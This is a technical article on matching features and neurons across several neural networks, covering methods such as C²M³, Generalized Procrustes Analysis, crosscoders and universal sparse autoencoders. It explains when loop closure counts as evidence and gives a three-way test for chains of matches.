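The matrix P_BᵀP_B is diagonal, with a 1 for each shared feature that B has and a 0 for each one it lacks. The composed match therefore loses the features that B lacks but never pairs a feature with the wrong partner. When matches are composed around a loop, each feature either returns to itself or disappears. For SAEs, the size of the shared space is hard to choose because nobody knows how many distinct features different training runs would produce.

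Loops can also help locate bad matches. With five networks, each pair belongs to three of the ten possible triangles. If the match between one pair is wrong and all the others are right, exactly those three triangles fail, and the match they share is the wrong one. *Fast, Accurate and Memory-Efficient Partial Permutation Synchronization* (Li, Shi and Lerman, 2022) estimates how corrupted each match is and proves that its method can separate corrupted matches from clean ones exactly, even if an adversary chose the corruption. The proof requires certain assumptions and no additional noise. Features of trained networks usually differ a little even when they match, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

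### Matching whole networks by their weights

C²M³, the method that Crisostomi and colleagues developed for merging networks, finds consistent permutations from the start instead of repairing pairwise ones. It uses only the networks' weights, with no input data. Let W_i be the weights of layer i in one network, and let P_i be the permutation between that layer's neurons and the shared order. In the shared order, the weights are

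W̃_i = P_iᵀW_iP_{i−1},

because reordering one layer's neurons also reorders the inputs to the next. C²M³ looks for the permutations that maximise the total similarity of these reordered weights,

sum over layers i and pairs of networks p, q of ⟨W̃_i of p, W̃_i of q⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds the products. Every network has one permutation per layer, so all loops close.

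To optimise this objective, Crisostomi and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm:

1. Start with the identity permutation for every layer of every network.
2. Compute how the total similarity would change with each entry of each permutation matrix.
3. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the permutations that best follow those changes.
4. Move part of the way towards them, choosing the step that increases the similarity most.
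5. Repeat until the improvement is negligible.

The intermediate matrices can contain fractions, which lets the algorithm move gradually between permutations. Crisostomi and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but this point may not be the best solution.

The researchers compared C²M³ with Git Re-Basin, which matches two networks at a time. Git Re-Basin optimises one layer at a time in random order, and the merged network's accuracy varied by up to 10% with that order. The researchers also used it to map each of three networks through the other two and back. The resulting weights were at a distance of about 41 from the originals, compared with 0 for C²M³. Only the 41 is an empirical finding, because C²M³'s algebra guarantees a distance of 0 if the code works, while nothing in Git Re-Basin determines in advance whether a loop will close.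 Counting the neurons that returned to their original positions would have given a closure rate for Git Re-Basin.

C²M³ also produced better merged networks in most of the experiments. When it merged five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network classified 69% of test images correctly. MergeMany, a version of Git Re-Basin for several networks, reached 50%. Both accuracies were measured after a step that corrects the scale of the averaged network's activations.

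This advantage must come from how well the two methods optimise the permutations, or from how well the scale correction works with each. Consistency alone cannot explain it, because MergeMany's final correspondences are also consistent. MergeMany repeatedly matches each network to the average of the others, so it too ends with a single permutation per layer for every network, and composing its correspondences around any loop of networks returns each unit to itself.

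On three ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, C²M³ did worse than MergeMany, with 7% accuracy against 30%. To explain this, Crisostomi and colleagues point to a group of three ImageNet networks in which A merges well with B, and B with C, but A merges poorly with C. Merging well is therefore not transitive either. They conclude that a consistent solution is limited by the hardest pair. That may be part of the explanation, but MergeMany faces the same constraint and did better. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), presents the method again and emphasises that the shared space favours no single network, but the ImageNet result suggests that the space can still depend heavily on one difficult pair.

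### Rotating every network towards the average

Generalized Procrustes Analysis (GPA) does for rotations what C²M³ does for permutations. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, adapted it to three or more neural networks. Let X_i be the activations of network i on a common set of inputs, and let U be a shared set of activations for those inputs. GPA chooses U and the rotations Ω_i to minimise

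sum over networks i of ‖X_iΩ_i − U‖².

It alternates between two steps. It sets U to the average of all the rotated activations, then rotates each network to fit U as closely as possible, using the Procrustes solution for a single pair. With U at the average, the quantity it minimises equals

(1/n) × sum over pairs i, j of ‖X_iΩ_i − X_jΩ_j‖².

GPA therefore minimises the total pairwise error among all sets of rotations that compose to the identity around every loop. Separate Procrustes fits minimise each pair's error without that restriction, so their total error on the inputs used for fitting is never higher.

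Achara and colleagues tested whether other networks could help align two that match poorly. They replaced 85% of the images for a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer with black-and-white edge maps. A direct rotation between the two networks worked poorly. They then added networks trained on ordinary photographs to the shared space, refitting it each time. To test the weak pair, they trained a linear classifier on one network's activations and applied it to activations mapped from the other, using ordinary test photographs. Accuracy rose steadily as they added more networks.

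A likely reason is that the average of many networks is a less noisy target than a single weak network. Fitting two weak networks directly to each other lets the errors of both affect the rotation between them, whereas fitting each to the shared space aligns it mainly with what the better networks have in common.

The shared space also makes it easy to add networks later. Achara and colleagues started with ten image networks and added ten more, fitting one new rotation each time and leaving the old ones fixed. When classifiers were transferred between the networks, their average accuracy was only 0.002 lower than if all the rotations had been refitted. A developer could add successive versions of a model in the same way, instead of chaining matches from each version to the next.

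### A correction for retrieval

Rotations preserve all distances within a network, and this can hurt retrieval because some of those distances reflect differences that other networks don't share. Generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA), which extends CCA to several networks, instead uses linear maps that can stretch some directions and shrink others to bring matched items closer.

Achara and colleagues propose a compromise called Geometry-Corrected Procrustes Alignment (GCPA). They first run GPA, then average the directions that the networks assign to each input in the shared space. Next, they train one small neural network, T, to move each network's direction for an input towards that input's average, and they penalize T for moving a direction too far.

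They tested these methods on transcripts of TED talks, with a separate language model for each language. A sentence counts as correctly matched if its nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation.

| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages | Worst pair of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotations | 57.1% | 47.1% | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| GPA | 57.2% | 47.4% | 43.3% | 23.6% |
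| GCCA | 62.8% | 53.1% | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| GCPA | 63.7% | 55.3% | 50.3% | 31.4% |

GPA and the separate rotations scored almost the same. Forcing the rotations to agree did not reduce accuracy here, but improved it only slightly. The larger gains came from GCCA and GCPA, which change the distances within each network.

The correction in GCPA also means that loops no longer close exactly. If x is an activation vector of A, the direct map to C gives T(xΩ_A)Ω_Cᵀ. Going through B gives

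T(T(xΩ_A)Ω_BᵀΩ_B)Ω_Cᵀ = T(T(xΩ_A))Ω_Cᵀ,

so the composed map applies the correction twice. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected maps need not be consistent. The method with the best retrieval in the table is therefore one that gives up strict consistency.

The correction may also be unsuitable for transferring individual features. Achara and colleagues compared the 25 directions along which activations vary most before and after the correction. The overlap between the two sets was at most about 0.05, on a scale where 1 means the same subspace. A feature's direction in the GPA space may therefore have a different role in the corrected space, even though the correction matches more sentences to their translations.

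### One dictionary for several networks

The methods so far align neurons or whole spaces, so researchers who want to match features still have to find them in each network. Universal SAEs and crosscoders learn one list of features for several networks, so feature 17 in network A automatically corresponds to feature 17 in networks B and C.

A universal SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each network. Let h_A, h_B and h_C be the networks' activations on the same input. When A supplies the activations, the SAE computes

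z = σ(E_Ah_A + b_A),
ĥ_A = D_Az + c_A,  ĥ_B = D_Bz + c_B,  ĥ_C = D_Cz + c_C.

Training reduces the errors of all three reconstructions, and the network that supplies z changes from step to step. This favours features that can be detected in one network's activations and that help reconstruct the activations of the others.

To decide whether a feature is shared, researchers can count how often it is active when each network supplies the activations. Let p_i be the share of those activations that comes from network i. The normalised entropy,

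−(sum over i of p_i log p_i) / log n,

is 1 if the feature is equally active for all n networks and 0 if it is active for only one. With three networks and shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, it is about 0.36. A high entropy is not enough, though. A feature that is active on dogs when A supplies the activations and equally often on cats when B does would also score well. Researchers therefore also need to measure how often the feature is active on the same inputs for every network.

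Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, combine the activations before computing the features. For two networks,

z = σ(E_Ah_A + E_Bh_B + b).

Each feature k has one activation zₖ but two decoder directions, one in each network. Training penalises the activation multiplied by the combined length of the two directions, so a direction that doesn't help reconstruct its network shrinks towards zero. The relative length

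rₖ = ‖dₖ in B‖ / (‖dₖ in A‖ + ‖dₖ in B‖)

is near 0 for a feature specific to A, near 1 for one specific to B, and near 0.5 for a shared one. The two networks' activations need to be on similar scales for this comparison to make sense.

The relative length can make a shared feature look specific to A, because the penalty may remove a weak direction from B even though B represents the property. It can also make a feature look shared when it is not. Suppose A represents dog snouts, B represents dog ears, and the two always appear together in the training photographs. One crosscoder feature could then have a snout direction in A and an ear direction in B, and its relative length would be 0.5.

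Photographs of snouts without ears would reveal that feature, because A and B would no longer respond together. To estimate how many features look shared by chance, one could also train another crosscoder after shuffling which of B's inputs goes with which of A's, and count the features that still have a relative length near 0.5.

### What a closed loop proves

If every link in a loop pairs two copies of the same feature, the loop must close, so when a loop doesn't close, at least one link does something else. That link may match a feature to the wrong partner, one feature may correspond to several, or the features may only resemble each other, as in the example of three SAEs in a plane. Comparing several overlapping loops may identify the faulty link, which one failed loop can't do alone.

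A closed loop is much weaker evidence, and it is no evidence at all if the method guarantees closure. For example, matching neurons by index, so that neuron 17 in one network always matches neuron 17 in another, would close every loop even though the order of neurons in each network is arbitrary. This is equivalent to mapping every network to a shared reference space with the identity matrix.

Closure does count as evidence when researchers fit the links separately and then check the loop. Random assignments would return only about one feature to itself, so a high return rate would show that the matches follow some common pattern, though not necessarily one based on what the features mean. For example, researchers could sort each SAE's features by how often they are active and match them by rank. The loops would close perfectly, but the tenth most active feature might respond to commas in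 one network and to plural nouns in another.

Matching by activations can have a subtler version of this problem. If all the training photographs of huskies contain snow, three networks might each have a feature that responds to both huskies and snow. The features would match well and the loops would close, so checking consistency would not reveal that the label "husky" is wrong in all three.

In one comparison by Kaneko and colleagues, forcing features to have the same index across layers did not make them correspond better. All layers of a language model used a common encoder, but each had its own decoder. Feature 17, for example, had the same encoder row in every layer, so following the indices around any loop of layers would return to the start. The researchers measured the share of each feature's connections that went to its five strongest successors in the next layer. In GPT-2 Small,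 this share was 18.5% with the common encoder and 20.6% with ordinary SAEs trained separately on each layer. The common encoder also scored lower in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-160m, and it preserved the model's output worst of all the methods compared.

Layers of one model do different jobs, so a single encoder may suit them less well than it would suit the same layer of several similar networks. The result also does not count against every shared list of features, since crosscoders, which allow each layer its own encoder and decoder, gave a share of 34.5% in GPT-2 Small. The same study's other controls showed that concentrated connections are only partial evidence that features match. Still, the common encoder guaranteed that features agreed in name but did not improve agreement in how they were connected.

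### Less noise or forced agreement

Defenders of shared spaces can reply that consistency is useful even if it isn't evidence, because fitting many networks together reduces noise. In the earlier model of noisy copies, suppose a common source accounts for half the variance of a feature in every network, and the remaining noise is independent. One network's copy then has a correlation of 0.50 with another's, 0.63 with the average of four others, and 0.67 with the average of ten. A correct match is therefore easier to detect when a feature is compared with the average than with any single network's copy.

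However, forced agreement can raise similarity on the inputs used for fitting. GCPA trains its correction to move all the networks towards their average, so higher agreement on those inputs is expected whether or not the average is right. Similarly, the cosine similarity of the weights in C²M³ was three times higher after reordering, but the algorithm searched for orders that would make the weights similar. Applying it to untrained networks would show how much of the increase such a search produces by itself.

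New inputs can help distinguish the two explanations. A researcher can fit a direct map from A to C and a map through the shared space on the same inputs, then compare them on inputs not used for either fit. For rotations, the comparison needs new inputs because separate fits have the lowest total error on the original ones. If the map through the shared space does better on the new inputs, the other networks probably helped remove noise. If it does worse, the requirement to agree probably distorted the match.

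By this test, pooling sometimes helps, but often only slightly. On TED talks, GPA beat separate rotations by at most 0.6 percentage points. When Achara and colleagues matched images to short class descriptions, GPA did slightly worse than separate rotations in all five groups of networks, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The gain was clearer for the weak pair trained on edge maps, which makes sense because a noisy direct comparison leaves more to improve.

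In C²M³, Crisostomi and colleagues ran a similar test for permutations. They matched five networks jointly, then merged only two of them. The merged pairs were more accurate than pairs matched without the other three networks. When they merged three or four networks, however, matching only those networks worked better. Additional networks can thus improve a match, but they also add constraints that may be irrelevant to the networks being merged.

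Achara and colleagues also tested a weak pair, a ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer, with no other networks in the shared space. They varied the proportion of edge maps among the images used for fitting. The figures are classification accuracies on 100 classes, so guessing would give 1%.

| Share of edge maps | Separate rotation | GPA | GCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.9% | 71.9% | 64.3% |
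| 75% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 56.8% |
| 100% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

GPA's advantage in the first two rows cannot come from pooling. With two networks, GPA minimises half the squared error that an ordinary Procrustes fit minimises, so both have the same best solutions. The advantage probably comes from details of the fitting, such as where GPA's iterations stop, and a gain of a few points in a larger group might have the same cause. The steady rise as networks were added is better evidence that pooling helps, since a fixed difference between the two procedures would not grow.

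In the GCPA column, forcing agreement lowered accuracy by about six points compared with a separate rotation. The correction moved both networks towards their average, which was a bad target because the two were poorly aligned. Achara and colleagues found that the correction recovered and overtook GPA once enough better networks had joined.

The effect of pooling also depends on which networks are added. In another experiment, Achara and colleagues added one network at a time to a corrected shared space built from five others and measured how well classifiers transferred among the original five. Adding DINOv2-L raised accuracy by 1.47 points. Adding a smaller DINOv2 network raised accuracy by 0.99 points when that network processed ordinary photographs but lowered it by 0.88 points when the network processed edge maps. If pooling works by removing noise, the added networks have to share the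 relevant signal. Shuffling their inputs would be a useful control, because any gain that remained could not come from shared features.

New inputs from the same source still cannot reveal errors common to all the networks. If the new photographs also show every husky in snow, the shared feature will pass again. The test needs inputs that break the association, such as photographs of huskies on grass and photographs of snow without dogs.

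## When a direct comparison is needed

Checking a chain of matches from network A to network C takes one extra comparison, however many networks lie between them. That comparison is usually worth making if a researcher cares about one particular pair of networks. The decision is harder when there are many networks, or when A and C are difficult to compare directly. There seems to be no published guideline on when a chain can replace a direct comparison. The closest advice is from Li and concerns single matches between SAEs. Li recommends screening them with the quick check at the edited layer, and testing the effect on the output when an edit's final effect matters.

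### Conditions that call for a direct comparison

Some reasons to distrust a chain of matches follow from mathematics, while others come from experiments, most of which tested single matches or the layers of one network.

| Condition | What can go wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The links are too weak to guarantee the similarity required | The features at the two ends may be unrelated | Mathematics |
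| A runner-up in C scores nearly as well as the chosen partner | A small difference between A and B can change which partner is best | Mathematics |
| The chain has several steps | Errors accumulate | Mathematics for the worst case, experiments on layers of one model for the typical loss |
| The intermediate network is smaller or had different training data | It may lack something that A and C share | Mathematics for size, experiments on pairs of models for training data |
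| Features split or merge | The chain may switch from one narrow feature to another | Idealised models, with examples from trained networks |
| The purpose is editing or monitoring | Matched features may have different effects or be active on different inputs | Experiments on single matches |

A researcher can check the runner-up without comparing A and C. Let θ be the angle between the matched features of A and B. Let φ₁ be the angle between B's feature and its best partner in C, and φ₂ the angle to the second best. A's feature is then at most φ₁ + θ from the best partner and at least φ₂ − θ from every other feature of C. The chain is certain to reach the nearest neighbour of A's feature if

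φ₂ − φ₁ > 2θ.

For a chain to pass this check, the runner-up's correlation with B's feature must be below 0.58 when both links are 0.95, and below 0.22 when both are 0.9. A chain that fails may still be right, but its features are good candidates for a direct comparison. The check applies to nearest-neighbour matches. In a one-to-one assignment, competition from other features can also change a feature's partner.

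The intermediate network's training objective may matter, as well as its size and data. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found that in most families of vision models, the number of neurons with a mutual nearest neighbour in an image generator grew steadily with model size. DINOv3 was an exception, and the paper suggests that extra constraints on its intermediate layers during training changed how it organises features. For SAEs, sparsity also matters. Balagansky and colleagues tried five sparsity levels on two neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and found that matching worked best at a particular level.

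For editing, a good average match rate can hide failures among the most important features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked SAE features by how much removing each one worsened a language model's predictions. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

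Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different set of features. When they removed the direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match. In two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top features matched without this correction, so the problem also depends on the model. A researcher who wants to carry edits along a chain should therefore check the features with the largest effects separately.

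Whether a direct comparison is needed also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Li points out that rejecting a good match only leaves it unused, whereas accepting a bad one leaves in place an edit that has a different effect. A wrong label is less serious if someone is only browsing features and will read the inputs that activate them. If a monitoring system uses the label to choose which requests to flag, the same mistake could let harmful requests through.

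### When an indirect route is acceptable or better

Sometimes A and C have no inputs in common. Suppose A processes only images and C only sounds, and no dataset pairs the two. If the images and sounds both have captions, a text model B can connect them.

A few shared inputs may be enough to compare two models directly. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, studied two embedding models that had processed partly overlapping collections of documents. Their method finds shared documents using only the stored vectors and a few pairs already known to match. It describes each document by its distances to nearby known pairs, adds the most confident new matches to the known ones, and repeats. With 15 known pairs, it found over 90% of the shared documents in one test with embeddings from Mistral and OpenAI.

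The documents found this way could serve as anchors for a direct map between the two models. The method works because short distances agree well across the two models, though long distances hardly agree at all. The agreement was much weaker for models without contrastive training, so the method may not work for them.

An indirect route can also be better when the direct comparison is noisy. The two image networks matched poorly because of their edge maps, but they aligned better through a shared space that included stronger networks. If a direct match often changes when researchers repeat it on new inputs, it is a poor standard for judging a chain of matches.

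When there are too many pairs to compare directly, a shared reference is usually safer than a long chain, because it puts any two networks two steps apart. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) gives some support for this within single language models, where it matched SAE features between neighbouring layers, from a middle layer to the last, and from the first layer to the last. A method that used a reference space found more pairs that a language model judged similar than the alternatives did, and was more accurate across many layers.

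### The cost for 20 networks

Twenty networks form 190 pairs, but matching each network to a separate shared reference network takes only 20 maps. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports that matching the neurons of two models took about 4 to 192 GPU-hours, depending on their size. At those rates, matching all 190 pairs would take 760 to 36,480 GPU-hours, compared with 80 to 3,840 for matching the 20 networks to the reference.

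There is little reason to avoid direct comparisons for small SAEs on the same layer. Li matched two SAEs with 6,144 features each in a median of 1.7 seconds on an Apple M4 processor, so matching all 190 pairs of 20 such SAEs would take about five and a half minutes. Suvorikova and colleagues compared every pair of 20 SAEs, though these had only 64 features each. The Hungarian algorithm's running time can grow with the cube of the number of features, so matching two SAEs with 131,000 features each might take several hours.

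Testing effects is slower. At the speed of Li's output test in layer 6 of DINOv2, testing all 6,144 matches for each of 190 pairs of SAEs would take about 15 days on one accelerator. Testing 128 matches per pair would take about seven hours.

A reasonable compromise is to relate every network to a shared reference, then directly compare a random sample of pairs and any pair that someone plans to use. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even if 10 random pairs all pass, about a quarter of the 190 pairs among 20 networks could still fail.

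### How matches depend on the data

Matches based on activations can change with the amount and type of data. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* varied the sample from 1,000 to 100 million tokens for Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and found that the set of matched neurons became more stable as the sample grew. The main experiments used 10 million tokens to balance stability against compute. For one pair of vision models, the matches had nearly stopped changing by 50,000 images.

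But matches that are stable on one kind of data may change on another. The same study matched two vision models on real photographs and again on generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones produced about 93% as many matches, and the two sets of matches overlapped by roughly 0.8 (their intersection divided by their union). These figures imply that about one in seven matches from the photographs did not appear with the generated images. The paper calls this effect modest. But if each link in a two-link chain independently had a one-in-seven chance of being lost, about a quarter of the chains would lose at least one link.

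These changes may not show up in overall scores. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs on stories about animals and stories about families. The average discrepancy between SAEs was only 2.6% higher for the family stories. But the way the mass of selected features was distributed among another SAE's features differed significantly between topics in 91 of 120 tests. The SAEs were the same for both topics, so the difference must have come from the choice of stories. The difference in average discrepancy did not appear consistently in larger models.

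Maps to a shared reference also depend on the inputs used to fit them. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) used such maps to score how similarly different networks represent each image. For bird images, maps fitted to many categories gave nearly the same scores as maps fitted only to birds. When those categories excluded birds, the scores for bird images had almost no correlation with those from the bird-only maps. Someone transferring features for medical text, for example, should therefore include medical text when fitting the maps.

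The comparison also needs enough inputs to determine the map. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes a useful check for rotations, which is to randomly fill in the part of the rotation that the data leave undetermined, several times, and measure how much the network's output changes on new inputs. The researchers used 512-dimensional activations and based their main conclusions on 1,000 or 5,000 inputs, treating 100 and 500 as stress tests.

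The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. Instead of using a fixed value such as 0.7, one can measure how similar matched features would be by chance. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which matches features of posts from an online forum, does this by shuffling each feature's activations across posts and running the Hungarian algorithm again. It accepts a real match only if the similarity is as high as the top few percent of the shuffled matches. This threshold is low when there is a lot of data. With 10 million independent inputs, almost all chance correlations would be below about 0.002, so a match could be statistically significant and still far too weak to use in a chain.

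### A three-way test

A researcher can test a chain between three particular networks as follows:

1. Choose the similarity score, matching rule and threshold in advance, and draw a random sample of features from A.
2. Divide the inputs into four sets of equal size, keeping each document whole.
3. Match all the features of A and B on the first set, B and C on the second, and A and C on the third.
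4. Follow each sampled feature from A through B to C, and count how often it reaches the same partner as the direct match.
5. Repeat all three matches on the fourth set to see how often each gives the same partner.
6. Shuffle the A–B matches among the sampled features and repeat step 4.
7. Ablate a subsample of the features and their matches in C.

Using separate inputs for the three matches prevents one coincidence in the data from affecting all of them. For example, two unrelated features might both be active in one unusual document. If every comparison included that document, the chain and the direct comparison could agree on the same wrong match.

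In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 features sampled from A have a strong match in B, and for 500 of these, the matched feature in B has a strong match in C. For 430 of those 500, the chain through B ends at the same feature in C as the direct match from A. The agreement, or closure rate, is 430/500, or 86%. If coverage means the share of all sampled features with a confirmed chain, it is 430/1,000, or 43%.

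Reporting agreement alone would make the chain look more useful than it is. A stricter threshold might leave 300 complete chains, 285 of which agree with the direct match. Agreement would rise to 95%, but coverage would fall to 28.5%. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* avoids a similar problem by keeping inactive and unmatched features in the denominator of its match rate. It also helps to report how many features have a strong direct match. If there were 610, the chain at the original threshold would have correctly recovered about 70% of them.

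#### The ceiling

Suppose the direct match gives the same partner on the third and fourth sets for 460 of the 500 features, or 92%. A chain whose matches are about as noisy will usually agree with the direct match on at most 92% of features. Li measured a similar limit for the output test, which gave the same result on two halves of the images for 98.9% of pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2.

A very accurate chain can exceed the ceiling set by the repeat rate, because that rate includes errors from two direct matches, while the chain is compared with only one. Suppose every feature has one true partner, each direct match finds it with probability p, and errors are independent and rarely coincide. Two repeats then agree with probability p², so p is the square root of the repeat rate. With a repeat rate of 92%, a perfect chain would agree with the direct match about 96% of the time (√0.92).

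The links have errors of their own. If q_AB, q_BC and q_AC are the three repeat rates, a correspondence that is truly transitive would give an agreement of about

√(q_AB · q_BC · q_AC).

If all three rates are 92%, the expected agreement is 88%, and noise in the matches would almost entirely explain the observed 86%. If the links instead repeat 99% of the time, the expected agreement is 95%, and some of the gap probably comes from matches that do not compose.

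The sets need to be the same size because smaller samples give noisier matches. Splitting the data in half for the direct match, while comparing the chain with a match on all the data, would make the ceiling too low. For correlations, researchers often correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a correlation r between two halves into 2r/(1 + r), so 0.73 would become 0.84. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context affects language models, uses this correction. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes a ceiling that also takes the square root of the corrected value. The formula applies to correlations, not to counts of identical partners, so using sets of equal size is simpler here.

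#### The floor and the uncertainty

With 500 shuffled matches, the floor should be around 0.2%, or one feature. A stricter test misaligns the inputs of two networks and matches their features again. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* did this for single matches using time shifts. Shifting preserves how the activations change from moment to moment, which shuffling individual moments would destroy.

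Agreement also doesn't show that the partners are good matches. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* notes this limit for encoder and decoder matching. The researcher should therefore also report how similar the features of A are to their direct partners in C.

With 500 complete chains, the 95% interval for an agreement of 86% runs from about 83% to 89%. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling features. Repeatedly resampling whole documents and matching the features again also accounts for uncertainty from the inputs, although the resulting intervals can be too narrow if a few rare documents have a large influence. The choice of networks may matter more. For five small SAEs, Suvorikova and colleagues found a standard error of 0.0038 from training seeds and 0.0018 from documents. A test on three networks should therefore be repeated with others before anyone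 generalizes its result.

#### Testing effects

Suppose the researcher ablates 100 of the 430 confirmed features and their partners in C, and 60 pairs have similar effects (another invented number). Then only about 26% of the original sample (43% × 60%) would have a chain suitable for editing, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 30%. The researcher should also ablate some of the 70 features whose composed and direct partners differ, along with both partners. If both partners have the same effect as the original, the disagreement may not matter.

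For SAEs on the same layer, checks that take less compute can replace most of these ablations. Li considered running the output test only when the check at the edited layer disagrees with a rule based on the two cosines, and accepting the prediction when they agree. In each setting, 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs would need the output test, but 13 to 27 of the accepted predictions would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for estimating how many features a chain preserves, but anyone who plans to edit a particular feature in C should run the output test on it.
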